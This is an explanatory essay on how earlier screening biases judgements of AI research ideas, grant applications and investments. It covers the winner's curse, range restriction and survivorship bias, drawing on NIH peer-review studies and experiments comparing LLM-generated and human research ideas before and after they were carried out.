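# How earlier screening biases judgements of AI systems and research approaches

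## What screening does to the candidates that remain

Screening means removing weaker options before a final choice, and AI developers do it before almost every expensive decision. Suppose researchers at an AI company have a thousand ideas for changing how the company trains its language models, such as different mixtures of text, architectures, or settings for the training algorithm. The company can't afford a large training run for each idea. Team leads read the proposals and drop most of them. Engineers test the rest on a very small model, keep the changes that lower its error, and repeat the comparison on a model ten times the size. A committee then reviews the results and recommends one change for the large run. That change has now passed four rounds of screening, and the managers who must approve the spending see a record in which it beat the alternatives every time.

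They have good reason to prefer it to an idea picked at random from the thousand, but they should expect it to do worse than its record, even if every test was fair and nobody exaggerated.

A few terms help in working out how much worse. A *candidate* is any model, method, research idea or project that competes with others to be chosen. A *screen* is an earlier round of review or testing that removes some candidates, and the *pool* is every candidate that entered the screen, including those it rejected. A candidate's *true quality* is how well it would do in the use that matters, which here is the large run. Screens measure true quality imperfectly, and a screen's *reliability* is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from true quality rather than noise. Reliability runs from 0, where the screen does no better than a lottery, to 1, where the scores are perfect.

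### A score made of quality and luck

Write s for a candidate's score, q for its true quality and e for noise:

s = q + e

The noise covers whatever would come out differently if the same people ran the same test again, such as which questions happened to be in the test set, the random starting point of a training run, or a reviewer's mood that morning. In the model it averages zero and has nothing to do with quality. Reliability is then a ratio of variances:

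h² = var(q) / var(s)

(The symbol comes from animal breeding, where the same arithmetic predicts how much of the parents' advantage will show up in the offspring.) If quality and noise both follow a normal curve, and the pool's average score is m, the expected true quality of a candidate with score s is

m + h² × (s − m)

When scores have a reliability of 0.5, a candidate that scores two points above the pool's average is, on average, one point better than the pool, and the other point is due to luck.

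For example, if a large pool has an average of zero, and quality and noise each have a variance of 1, then scores have a variance of 2, a standard deviation of 1.41 and a reliability of 0.5. If the top 10% pass, the cutoff is a score of 1.81.

The survivors average 2.48 on the score and 1.24 in true quality. The screen has worked by any ordinary standard, since the average survivor is better than about 89% of the pool and only one survivor in twenty is worse than the pool's average. But the scores overstate the survivors' quality by 1.24, which is as large as their real advantage. The screen also makes more mistakes than one would expect from the averages. A little under half of the survivors belong to the true best tenth of the pool, so a little over half of that tenth have been rejected.

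If the engineers test the survivors again, with the same kind of test and fresh noise, the average score drops from 2.48 to 1.24, even though the candidates haven't changed. This is *regression to the mean*, the fall towards the average that appears when people choose candidates for their high scores and then measure them again. The rejects would rise slightly, by 0.14 on average. In practice, something usually does change between two rounds of testing, and it is easy to blame the fall on that change. If round two used a larger model, the engineers may well conclude that the ideas "do not scale". That may be true, but this statistical model predicts a fall of 1.24 even for ideas that scale perfectly.

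### Why the survivors are hard to tell apart

The scores also become much less useful for ranking the candidates that remain. The correlation between score and true quality falls from 0.71 across the whole pool to 0.38 among those candidates.

This is *range restriction*, the weakening of the link between score and outcome when only high scorers remain in view. The underlying relation has not changed at all: one extra point of score still goes with half a point of extra quality, among the survivors as in the pool. But the survivors' scores lie close together (their standard deviation is 0.58, against 1.41 in the pool), while the scatter of true quality around any given score is as wide as before. A small signal now sits in the same amount of scatter. If r is the correlation in the pool and u is the survivors' standard deviation of scores divided by the pool's, the correlation among the survivors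 is

r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here r is 0.71 and u is 0.41, which gives 0.38. The formula assumes that the screen used the score and nothing else, and that the relation between score and quality is a straight line with even scatter around it. A stricter screen makes the effect stronger:

| Share that passes | Average score | Average true quality | Correlation of score and quality | Correlation of quality and luck |
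|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Top half | 1.13 | 0.56 | 0.52 | −0.47 |
| Top tenth | 2.48 | 1.24 | 0.38 | −0.71 |
| Top hundredth | 3.77 | 1.88 | 0.30 | −0.82 |

An organisation will therefore underrate its screen if it checks only whether the scores of the candidates it accepted predict how they turned out. In the example, it would find that scores explain about 14% of the variation in quality, when they explain 50% in the pool, and it might drop a useful test as a result. To correct the error it needs u, and to calculate u it needs the scores of the candidates it rejected.

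A new test is more reliable among the survivors than the old scores, but less reliable than it would be in the full pool. Suppose the company gives the survivors a new test that is as noisy as the old one. The survivors differ less in true quality than the pool did (a variance of 0.58 instead of 1), so noise accounts for more of the variation in their scores, and the test's reliability is 0.37 instead of the 0.50 it would have been in the pool. Late-stage reviewers often disagree about which finalist is best. Some of that disagreement would exist even if they were as skilled as the first-round reviewers, because the finalists are harder to tell apart.

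The last column of the table shows how screening changes the relationship between quality and luck. They are unrelated in the pool, by assumption, but among the survivors of the 10% screen their correlation is about −0.71. This is because every survivor needed a total of at least 1.81. A candidate with a quality of 2 could reach that with slightly bad luck, but one with a quality of 0.5 needed a lot of good luck. So among the survivors, the weaker candidates' scores tend to overstate their quality the most.

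The same arithmetic applies if the two ingredients are both real merits. Let a funding panel add up a mark for originality and a mark for sound execution, let the two be unrelated among all the proposals, and let the top tenth through. Among the funded projects originality and sound execution will have a correlation of −0.71, and someone who knows only the funded projects could write a persuasive essay on why original researchers are careless. (Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox.)

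### Choosing the single best candidate

Often only the candidate with the highest score goes forward. That score tends to be above the candidate's true quality, an effect called the *winner's curse*. The name comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) extended the idea from auctions to decisions in general, so the effect is also called the optimizer's curse. Its example is an executive whose analysts recommend the option with the highest estimated value, and who recalls that earlier recommendations turned out worse than promised.

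Their argument applies even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero whatever the option's real value. In their simplest example, three options each have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The analysts recommend the option with the highest estimate, which averages 0.85, so the executive expects 0.85 and gets zero. With two options the average disappointment is 0.56, with four it is 1.03, and with ten it is 1.54. Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, quotes a textbook figure of about 2 for thirty options. Each further option adds less to the disappointment than the one before, but the total keeps growing.

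*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short general proof. Analysts choose the option with the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, while its true value is at most as high. The chosen option's error (estimate minus true value) is therefore at least as large as the truly best option's error. Noise in the estimates doesn't affect which option is truly best, so that option's error averages zero. The chosen option's error must then average zero or more.

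A recommendation can be biased even when every estimate behind it is unbiased. Smith and Winkler explain why in a passage that a reader quotes below Muehlhauser's post. Estimates are unbiased if, for a given true value, they average out to that value. But people making a decision have only the estimate, and need to know what true value goes with it on average. In the score model, candidates with a quality of 2 have scores that average 2, so the test is unbiased. But the executive sees only the scores, and candidates with a score of 2 have a quality that averages 1.

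*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the bias for any procedure that picks whatever looks best on a sample of data. It uses Jensen's inequality, which here implies that the average of the highest estimate is at least as high as the highest of the averages. The paper also relates this bias to overfitting in machine learning. A training algorithm tries an enormous number of parameter settings and keeps those that do well on the training data, so its score on that data tends to overstate how well it will do on new data. Practitioners have long distrusted that score and use a *held-out test*, a test on data that played no part in the choice. They are often less strict when people or scripts pick among finished models.

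Real differences between the options make the curse milder than in the three-option example. If one option is far better than the others, it will usually have the highest estimate too, and its estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose true values lie a distance Δ apart, with the noise still at a standard deviation of 1. An error in the simulation made their published figures too low, so the figures here come from their 2007 correction. At Δ = 1 the analysts pick the best option 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54 (the original paper had 0.22). At Δ = 2 they pick it 92% of the time and the disappointment is 0.21 (originally 0.05). The curse therefore fades more slowly than the original figures suggested, and it is still noticeable when the choice is nearly always correct. The spacing also affects how well different methods correct the bias. *Valuing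 Winners* (2026) reports that cross-fitting, which chooses on one part of the data and measures on another, performs best when the options are similar, while resampling methods often do well at moderate differences.

The other is shared error. Smith and Winkler imagine two options of equal value whose estimates are each either too high or too low by a fixed amount, with even odds. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the analysts will pick it, so on average they overstate the value by half the fixed amount. If the errors always go the same way, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, and the overstatement averages zero. AI tests have much shared error, since candidates usually face the same questions. A test set that happens to be easy raises every candidate's score, so it doesn't help any one of them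 win, but the company still overestimates all of them on that occasion.

When candidates do differ in quality, the size of the overstatement has a compact formula. For the highest scorer of K candidates, with normal quality and noise, it is

(1 − h²) × (standard deviation of scores) × (expected maximum of K standard normal draws)

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) use this form to study language models that rewrite their own instructions, leaving error common to all the candidates out of h² and the standard deviation. The last factor is 1.03 for K = 4 and 1.77 for K = 16. They warn against a popular shortcut, √(2 ln K), which gives 1.67 for K = 4 and is only accurate for large K. In the running example, the best of four candidates scores 0.73 above its true quality, and the best of sixteen scores 1.25 above. Because the reliability is 0.5, the real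 gain from testing more candidates grows exactly as fast as the overstatement, so testing sixteen instead of four is still worthwhile, though the company gets only half the gain the scoreboard shows.

Smith and Winkler's three options are equally good, so there is no real variation among them and h² is zero. The formula then gives 0.85, the same figure they report.

### Why the most uncertain candidates win

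The table shows the best of sixteen candidates under a precise test, the test from the running example, and a very noisy test. Only the noise differs between the three cases, and the variance of the candidates' true quality is 1 in each.

| Variance of noise | Reliability | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 0.9 | 1.87 | 1.68 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
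| 9 | 0.1 | 5.60 | 0.56 | 5.04 |

The least accurate test produces the winner with the highest estimated value and the lowest actual value. This would do limited harm if every candidate went through the same test, since the company would be comparing like with like. But the evidence is usually uneven. Some ideas have large experiments behind them, while others have only a single run or a rough calculation. If they are all ranked on one list by estimated value, the poorly measured ones crowd the top, as well as the bottom, where no one looks.

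A commenter on Muehlhauser's post illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One box held 50 coins and had an accurate label. The other nine held 45 each, but their labels were off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. The commenter generated labels of 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54 for them. Someone who went by the labels would rank the best box sixth and take the one marked 60, which held 45 coins. The bias changed the decision as well as the expectation. That cannot happen when all the estimates are equally noisy and start from the same average, because correcting for the bias then shrinks them all by the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged.

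People handle the everyday version of this problem without mathematics. *Error Adjusted Expected Value* (2011) repeats an example in which a restaurant with 200 reviews and an average of 4.75 stars should rank above one with three reviews and an average of 5, because three reviews are too few to move anyone far from the belief that the place is ordinary. The formal remedy, *shrinkage*, similarly moves a measured score towards the average of its group, and moves it further when the score is less reliable. An average based on three reviews therefore moves a long way, while one based on 200 hardly changes.

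A pass mark can produce this sort of bias even when there are no rival candidates. Hu and Tang work out the case of a single change that makes a system worse by exactly one standard deviation of the measurement noise. The measurement is unbiased, and the developers adopt the change only if it measures as an improvement. It passes by luck about one time in six. In those cases the error averages 1.53 standard deviations, so the harmful change looks on average like a gain of about half a standard deviation. Because the developers tested only one change, they have no record of a contest that might have made them suspicious.

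### Judging the pool by its survivors

People also use survivors to judge where they came from, such as whether a laboratory has good ideas or whether a research approach tends to work. *Survivorship bias* is the error of judging a whole pool, or a method, from the candidates that were not removed. In the running example, the survivors' true quality averages 1.24 and the pool's averages zero. An outsider who measured the survivors perfectly and took them as typical of the company's ideas would overestimate the ideas' average quality by 1.24. Better measurement of the survivors cannot correct this error, because the other 90% of the ideas are missing.

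*J-Shape of Performance Persistence* describes how competition removes the weaker members of a population and leaves a biased subset to observe. The best figures come from finance, where researchers can often recover the records of funds that failed. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* compares samples of surviving funds with data that include closed funds. Leaving out the closed funds raises measured average performance by 0.07% a year in one-year samples and by about 1% a year in samples longer than fifteen years. The bias grows because funds tend to close after several bad years, so more of the bad ones disappear over a longer period. An AI research approach with a long history of published successes deserves the same suspicion, and probably more, because hardly anyone records abandoned attempts.

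Survivorship distorts more than averages. In the same fund data, the evidence that good performance persists is weaker when the sample includes only survivors. This resembles range restriction, because the missing funds include those that did badly and went on doing badly, which would have been the clearest evidence of persistence. A later version of *Mutual Fund Survivorship* adds that comparisons between kinds of fund go wrong when the characteristic being compared is related to the survivor bias in performance, and that the resulting errors can be large. The same problem could affect a comparison of speculative and conservative AI projects that reached a large training run. If reviewers demanded more impressive early results from the speculative projects, the speculative survivors would look better than the conservative ones, but this would be little help in deciding which kind of project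 a funder should start.

Survivorship can create a spurious pattern. A fund with a terrible first period stays in the sample only if it recovers in the second, so among survivors the worst early performers may seem to do rather well later. A plot of later performance against early performance then has a J shape. *J-Shape of Performance Persistence* proposes a statistical test to distinguish this shape from the steady rise that real persistence would produce, and finds the steady rise in mutual funds. So the bias is not always strong enough to matter, and sometimes the data can show whether it is.

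### Noise and the wrong measure

The effects described so far come from luck, which averages out. If the company runs its test on four times as many questions, the variance of the noise from the choice of questions falls to a quarter, reliability rises, and the winner's curse shrinks. Many disappointments in AI would remain even with more questions, because the test measured the wrong thing.

A *proxy* is a measure used in place of the outcome that matters because it is easier to obtain. The training error of a small model is a proxy for the usefulness of a large one, and a multiple-choice exam is a proxy for competence at a job. Suppose some candidates have a stable skill at the proxy that doesn't help with the real task. Call this skill b, and let it replace luck in the running example, with the same variance of 1, so that s = q + b. The survivors of the 10% screen still average 2.48 on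 the score and 1.24 in true quality. But when the engineers retest them on fresh questions of the same kind, they average 2.48 again. A held-out test or a thousand more questions would also confirm the first result and make the engineers more confident in it, but the gap of 1.24 between score and true quality would appear only in real use.

Real scores mix luck and knack. If each accounts for half of the unwanted variance, the survivors will average 2.48 at first, 1.86 on a retest and 1.24 in use. A team that stops at the retest will believe it has dealt with the winner's curse when it has dealt with only half of it. The team will probably overrate its test too, because two runs correlate at 0.75, which looks reliable, even though only half of the variation in scores comes from true quality.

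*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an extreme case in which the error comes from the predictive model. Analysts have data on treatments spread evenly between 0 and 1, fit a one-parameter model by least squares, and choose the treatment with the highest predicted outcome. The best treatment is at t₀. The model predicts that the chosen treatment will achieve a fraction (1 + t₀)/2 of the best achievable outcome, or 95% if t₀ is 0.9, but it actually achieves zero. The bias does not depend on sample size, because random error plays no part in it. The model can be accurate over most of the range, but choosing the highest prediction leads to the region where it overestimates most. This is still a selection effect, since a treatment picked at random would seldom fall in that region, but the remedy is a better model or a trial of the recommended treatment.

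Some disappointments don't involve selection. If engineers compare a new training method with a badly tuned version of the old one, they will overestimate the gain even if they tried no other new method. The error will persist however often they repeat the comparison, until someone tunes the old method properly.

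## Grant review and the missing record of rejected applications

Research funders have screened proposals for decades, and the fullest record of how well this screening works comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Researchers have used this record to study whether reviewers' scores predict how projects turn out. Nearly all of their evidence comes from projects that NIH funded, because unfunded projects usually produce no output to count.

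### From a reviewer's score to a grant

NIH sends each application to a panel of outside scientists called a study section. At least three of them read it closely and give it a preliminary score from 1 (best) to 9. The panel then discusses roughly the better half of its applications, all its members score those again, and NIH averages the new scores. To compare applications across panels, NIH converts the average into a *percentile score*, the percentage of the panel's applications that scored as well or better. A lower percentile is better, so an application with a percentile of 5 is in the top 5%.

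Each NIH institute has its own budget, and for a long time each mostly worked down its ranked list of applications until the money ran out. About half of them used a fixed cut-off, or *payline*, according to *Washington Update*, the newsletter of FASEB, a federation of biology societies.

NIH did not treat the score cut-off as absolute. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, traced 39,337 new applications from 2007 and 2008 for the R01, NIH's main grant for a single research project. NIH funded 17.4% of them, including about 95% of those with scores in the best tenth, 57% of those between the 15th and 20th percentiles (lower is better), and 3% of those between the 35th and 40th. About 15% of the grants went to applications that would not have been funded on scores alone, because institute staff saw some reason to prefer them.

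### What the scores predict among funded grants

Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, studied 137,215 R01 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They counted the papers that acknowledged each grant within five years, the citations to those papers up to 2013, and the patents that drew on the work. The grants had an average review percentile of 14.2, with a standard deviation of about 10 points. A percentile 10 points worse was associated with 14.6% fewer papers and 18.6% fewer citations.

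Grants with better scores might lead to more papers and citations only because reviewers favour applicants with strong records, which anyone could identify from their CVs. To test this, Li and Agha compared grants from the same panel and year, and adjusted for the applicants' publications, earlier grants, degrees and institutions. The gap shrank to 7.3% for papers and 14.8% for citations. It was wider for papers in the most cited 0.1%, where a score 10 points worse was associated with 22.1% fewer papers.

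Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They analysed only the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, because NIH's funding cut-offs were seldom more lenient than that. Within this group, the score explained 0.78% of the variation in citations. For a random pair of grants, one from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant has the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of zero, the best possible, 17% earned no citations. Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers might identify the top 20% of applications, and that the agency could then choose among them by lottery or according to its priorities.

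These numbers are compatible with Li and Agha's. Fang and colleagues' fitted line falls by 9.6 citations for each percentile point, so a grant at the 5th percentile should average almost 100 citations more than one at the 15th, but individual grants vary around the average with a standard deviation of about 600. A difference of 100 citations matters a good deal to an agency that funds thousands of projects, even though it is very hard to detect when comparing two grants.

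Their further claim, that most applications between the 3rd and 20th percentiles are indistinguishable, is weaker. They found no significant difference between grants at neighbouring percentiles, but such a comparison would usually miss a steady fall of 9.6 citations per percentile point. With about 5,000 grants at each percentile and that much scatter, the difference between two neighbouring averages has a standard error of roughly 12 citations. Across the whole range, the fall is 28 times its standard error, although some of it comes from the very best scores, where Li and Agha also found the steepest relation.

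Fang and colleagues also objected that Li and Agha included grants with percentiles above 40, which would have no chance of funding today. According to a review of this literature on the blog Nintil, this probably doesn't matter, because Li and Agha fitted their curves locally and the part below the 40th percentile would look the same without those grants. Fang and colleagues also pointed out that citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while cut-offs tightened, so better scores would go with more citations even if reviewers had no insight. Li and Agha's comparison within the same panel and year largely resolves this objection, because the fall in citations there was 19.6%, slightly more than in the raw data.

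Averaging grants before analysing them can make the link between review scores and citations look much stronger. In *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures*, Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues (2014) examined the 227 projects that another biomedical programme funded out of 2,063 applications. They averaged together all the projects with the same score, and found that scores explained 44% of the variation in citations among the resulting 21 averages. The averaging removed most of the scatter, so the 44% can't be compared with Fang and colleagues' 0.78%, which describes individual grants.

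### Why funded grants cannot settle the question

Lindner and Nakamura argued that no study of funded grants could validate or discredit the review scores. They worked at the NIH centre that runs the reviews, so they had an interest in the answer, but their argument doesn't depend on their authority. Part of it concerns range restriction, because funded applications cover only a narrow range of scores. In their data, 97% of the funded applications had a percentile of 30 or better.

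The formula from the previous section gives an idea of the damage. Suppose scores follow a normal curve and NIH funds exactly the best 17.4%. The standard deviation of scores among the funded is then about 0.45 of what it was among all applicants, and the relation between scores and results weakens as follows:

| Correlation across all applications | Correlation among the funded | Variation explained among the funded | Average gain over funding at random |
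|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.9% | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.19 | 3.8% | 0.59 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 10% | 0.89 |

The gain is measured in standard deviations of the projects' results. In the top row, the score looks worthless among the funded grants, but an agency that used it would still do noticeably better than one that chose applications at random. That row is close to what Fang and colleagues found, since explaining 0.78% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of 0.09.

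The figure of 0.2 can't be taken as the true correlation, because the estimate depends on how percentiles relate to citations among applications that NIH didn't fund, and there are no data on those. Applying the formula to raw percentiles, instead of scores on a normal curve, gives a correlation of about 0.42 across all applications from the same finding. But this assumes that citations keep falling by 9.6 per point up to the 100th percentile, and at that rate they would reach zero at around the 40th.

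The correlation can also fall further than the formula predicts. Lindner and Nakamura cite a test for trainee pilots from a 1949 book by the psychologist Robert Thorndike. Its scores correlated 0.64 with completing the training, but only 0.18 among the 13% of applicants who scored best, where the formula predicts about 0.34. The difference may arise because the outcome was pass or fail, which breaks the formula's assumption of a straight-line relationship with even scatter. Measuring the 0.64 correlation requires letting applicants with poor scores train too.

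The few funded applications with poor scores cannot stand in for the rejected ones, because institute staff chose them for their other merits. Li and Agha found that among the 1% of grants with percentiles above 50, worse scores went with more citations. This is probably because the worse an application's score, the more impressive it had to be in other ways for staff to overrule the panel, rather than because reviewers' judgement reverses at the midpoint. It is the same negative correlation among survivors described earlier, with the staff's opinion in place of luck.

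Institutes also change the projects they fund. They negotiate with applicants about the weaknesses reviewers identified, and Lindner and Nakamura found deeper cuts to budgets and durations where scores were worse. Fixing weaknesses would make poorly scored projects do better than their scores implied, so scores would look less predictive than they were. Smaller budgets would have the opposite effect. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger, so critics and defenders of peer review can each cite a bias that supports their case.

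Their last objection is that citations are only a proxy for scientific value. Researchers tend to cite striking results, including ones that turn out to be false, more than equally relevant small or null results. This problem is separate from selection, so even perfect records of every rejected application would not fix it.

### Designs that reach past the cut-off

A direct test would be to fund applications at random across the whole range of scores and carry out the projects as proposed. Lindner and Nakamura ask for roughly this. Agencies are unlikely to spend much on applications their reviewers consider bad, so researchers have looked for approximations.

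The 2009 economic stimulus in the United States gave NIH extra money, which it used to fund applications that would otherwise have gone unfunded. Nintil reports a 2015 comparison by Park and colleagues, which found that, per dollar, NIH's regular projects produced 17.9% more publications than the stimulus projects, and their publications had 12.5% more impact. The extra grants had percentiles of about 20 to 30, by Nintil's guess, so this is evidence that reviewers could tell good applications from slightly less good ones. It is probably the best evidence in the reviewers' favour, though staff chose which of the near misses to fund.

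Another approach is to follow the rejected applicants. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) used UK Medical Research Council files on the 2,030 people who applied for early-career awards between 2006 and 2016. Reviewers turned down 1,171 at an early stage, and a board chose 408 of the remaining 859. The study compared those 408 with rejected finalists, after weighting the two groups to match on age, earlier publications, earlier income and other characteristics. The winners later raised much more research money. Overall, they did not publish more or attract more citations, although women who won were cited more than women who lost.

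The study was designed to measure how an award affects a career, but its results also bear on the board's judgement. If the board could see promise beyond what was on paper, and the money also helped, winners should have outperformed the rejected finalists on publications and citations, but they didn't. The comparison has a selection problem, because it excludes 45 rejected finalists who won an early-career award elsewhere and were probably among the strongest. Including them would, if anything, make the board's judgement look worse.

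Researchers can separate the effect of money from the effect of merit by comparing applicants just above and just below a cut-off, who differ in little except whether they got the grant. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, did this for junior scientists who applied for R01 grants between 1990 and 2005. The 561 narrow winners and 623 near misses did not differ significantly beforehand on any of 11 characteristics. Over the next five years, 16.1% of the near misses' papers were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the narrow winners' papers.

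Survivorship bias is unlikely to explain all of the near misses' advantage over narrow winners. The figures cover only people who stayed in the NIH system, and a near miss raised the chance of leaving it for good by about 12.6 percentage points over ten years. To test whether this explained the gap, Wang and colleagues removed narrow winners until both groups had lost the same share. They removed those with many papers and few hits, which favoured the winners who remained, but the near misses still came out ahead. However, the estimates that use the jump at the cut-off most directly only just reach statistical significance (p-values of 0.041 and 0.046).

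A cut-off study reveals little about applications far from the line, but it can make other comparisons easier to interpret. *The Effects of Research & Development Funding on Scientific Productivity* describes how Jacob and Lefgren used the same design on NIH applications from 1980 to 2000. Stavropoulou and Viney report the result, that a grant worth about $1.7 million led to roughly one additional publication over five years. Li and Agha had left out unfunded applicants because the money itself might raise output. If its effect is that small, rejected applicants' later work is a usable but rough guide to what NIH turned away. It is rough because applicants may find other money or change topic, so their later work can be poor evidence about the rejected project.

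Partly random funding makes the effect of a grant easier to measure. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes the usual version, in which reviewers discard weak proposals and a draw decides among the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded its Explorer Grants this way since 2013. The draw creates funded and unfunded groups that differ only by chance, so comparing them can show what the money achieves. The comparison can't test the reviewers' ranking if they never ranked the proposals, and it excludes the proposals they discarded. To test the reviewers' judgement of all the proposals, they would have to score every one, and the funder would have to keep the scores but ignore them in the draw.

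Published work on these lotteries has often dealt with other matters. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* surveyed Explorer Grant applicants. A quarter of them thought randomisation was inappropriate for the scheme, and support was higher among those who had won. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* sketches a trial in which some fundable proposals to a British health programme would go to a lottery and others to the usual committee, with benefit to patients as the outcome. The paper presents the trial as a thought experiment and reports no results.

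### Changes to the NIH record

Some of these studies will be harder to repeat. A cut-off study needs a sharp change in the chance of funding at a known score, but NIH no longer allows paylines, as Adams, Aklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *NIH Institute and Center Director Perspectives on Implementing the NIH Unified Funding*. Institute directors now weigh merit alongside career stage, geography and other considerations. Fewer applications will receive a final score, because NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reduces the share that most panels discuss from about half to 30–35%. The funded range has also narrowed. DrugMonkey (2026), in *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes*, puts the success rate at about 13% in the 2025 fiscal year, down from about 20%, with near-certain funding only up to the 4th percentile.

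NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) proposes another change that could help or harm. Applicants and NIH's own funding staff would learn only whether an application fell in the top quarter, the second quarter or the undiscussed half. This was still a proposal at the start of November 2026. In *My Response to Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes from NIH Peer Review*, Marcum (2026) objects that a broad category cannot distinguish a narrow miss from an application that needs a complete redesign, and wants NIH to publish the scores of all applications, funded and unfunded.

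Hiding scores from the staff might, however, help researchers study whether scores predict results. NIH would still calculate the scores, but if staff chose within the top quarter without seeing them, funding would follow the scores less closely and the funded grants would cover more of that quarter's range. The choice would not be random, because staff would still read the critiques. The change would help only if NIH kept the scores and let researchers link them to results.

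### Reading an AI funder's or investor's record

The same limits apply to organisations that fund AI research or invest in AI companies. A funder may cite the influential papers its projects produced as evidence of good judgement, and an investor may cite how quickly its companies grew. Suppose, using the model from the previous section, that one funder receives ordinary proposals, with an average quality of zero, and picks the top tenth with a screen whose reliability is 0.5. A second funder is famous, attracts proposals with an average quality of 1.24, and chooses among them by lottery. Both funders' chosen projects have an average quality of 1.24, so the two would look equally good if judged by average results. The difference is in the rejected proposals, which average −0.14 for the first funder and 1.24 for the second.

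This matters when deciding which funder to trust with more money. The first funder's judgement would be useful with any pool of applicants, but the second would lose its good results if the strong applicants went elsewhere. The funding itself may also contribute to success, particularly if an investor's backing helps a company recruit staff and raise more capital. Assessing a funder's judgement therefore requires at least the original scores of every applicant and the later results of those who were rejected. Preferably, it would also include a comparison of applicants just above and just below the cut-off, to estimate how much the money helped.

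Rejected AI proposals may be easier to trace than rejected biomedical ones because some go ahead anyway. A start-up can raise money from another investor, and some research ideas need little more than a researcher's time and modest computing. But the proposals that go ahead have often passed someone else's screen, so they tend to be better than rejected proposals as a whole. A list of the famous companies an investor turned down is even more selective, because it includes only those that succeeded. Without the number that failed, it can't show how often the investor was wrong.

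## Research ideas scored before and after they are carried out

NIH rarely funds the applications its reviewers dislike, so little is known about how those projects would have turned out. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto at Stanford University avoided this gap by choosing which research ideas to test at random. They collected ideas from people and from a language model, asked experts to score the written ideas, and later paid other researchers to carry out the ones selected.

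### From 4,000 ideas to a shortlist

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, considered only ideas about prompting, meaning how to word and arrange a language model's instructions, because such projects need little computing. They set seven topics, such as coding and factual accuracy, and 49 researchers wrote one proposal each, taking 5.5 hours on average. The team matched each human proposal with one on the same topic from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024.

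The model's proposals went through two filters. For each topic, the model generated 4,000 short ideas, with related papers in its prompt, and a program discarded any that closely resembled an earlier one. This left only about 200 per topic. New batches contained more and more repeats, so another 4,000 would have added few new ideas. The same model then ranked the remaining ideas in a five-round tournament, choosing the better of two proposals in each pairing. Across the seven topics, the team took the 49 top-ranked ideas out of about 1,400 distinct ones, or 3.5%. Si also picked 49 of the model's ideas by hand, as a separate group, and only 17 of them were also among the ranker's 49.

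The ranker had seemed usable in an earlier test. The team gave it pairs of papers from a 2024 AI conference, one accepted and one rejected, both rewritten as proposals, and it picked the accepted paper 71.4% of the time. It did much worse on the study's own ideas. When the team took the quarter of ideas that reviewers scored highest and the quarter they scored lowest, the ranker's scores matched the reviewers' grouping 53.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The reviewers also agreed little with one another. When the team split them into two groups, the groups' verdicts matched 56.1% of the time, compared with 71.9% for reviewers of full papers at the same conference.

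Both figures are rough. The published percentages are consistent with a test of about 60 ideas, which implies a standard error of about 6 points, so the ranker may have been no better than guessing or as good as the reviewers. Range restriction may also have lowered the ranker's figure, because it had already put many of the tested ideas at the top of its list. Even so, there is little evidence that the tournament improved the shortlist much.

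The human ideas were screened less strictly. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on. The study therefore compared the top few per cent of a model's output, as ranked by a poor judge, with roughly average ideas from people.

The 79 reviewers did not know which ideas came from the model. On a scale from 1 to 10, they gave the ranker's picks an average of 5.62 for novelty and the human ideas 4.86. For how well they expected the method to work, the averages were 5.48 and 5.10, which is not a significant difference. The overall score correlated at 0.85 with the excitement score but only 0.10 with the feasibility score, so reviewers seem to have paid little attention to whether anyone could carry out the project.

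### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas. The team gave each researcher a random idea from their preferred topics without revealing its source. Researchers could change details such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. They worked for 103 hours on average, then handed in their code and a short paper. A panel of 58 reviewers, who also did not know the source of the ideas, scored the results on a form much like the earlier one.

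| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

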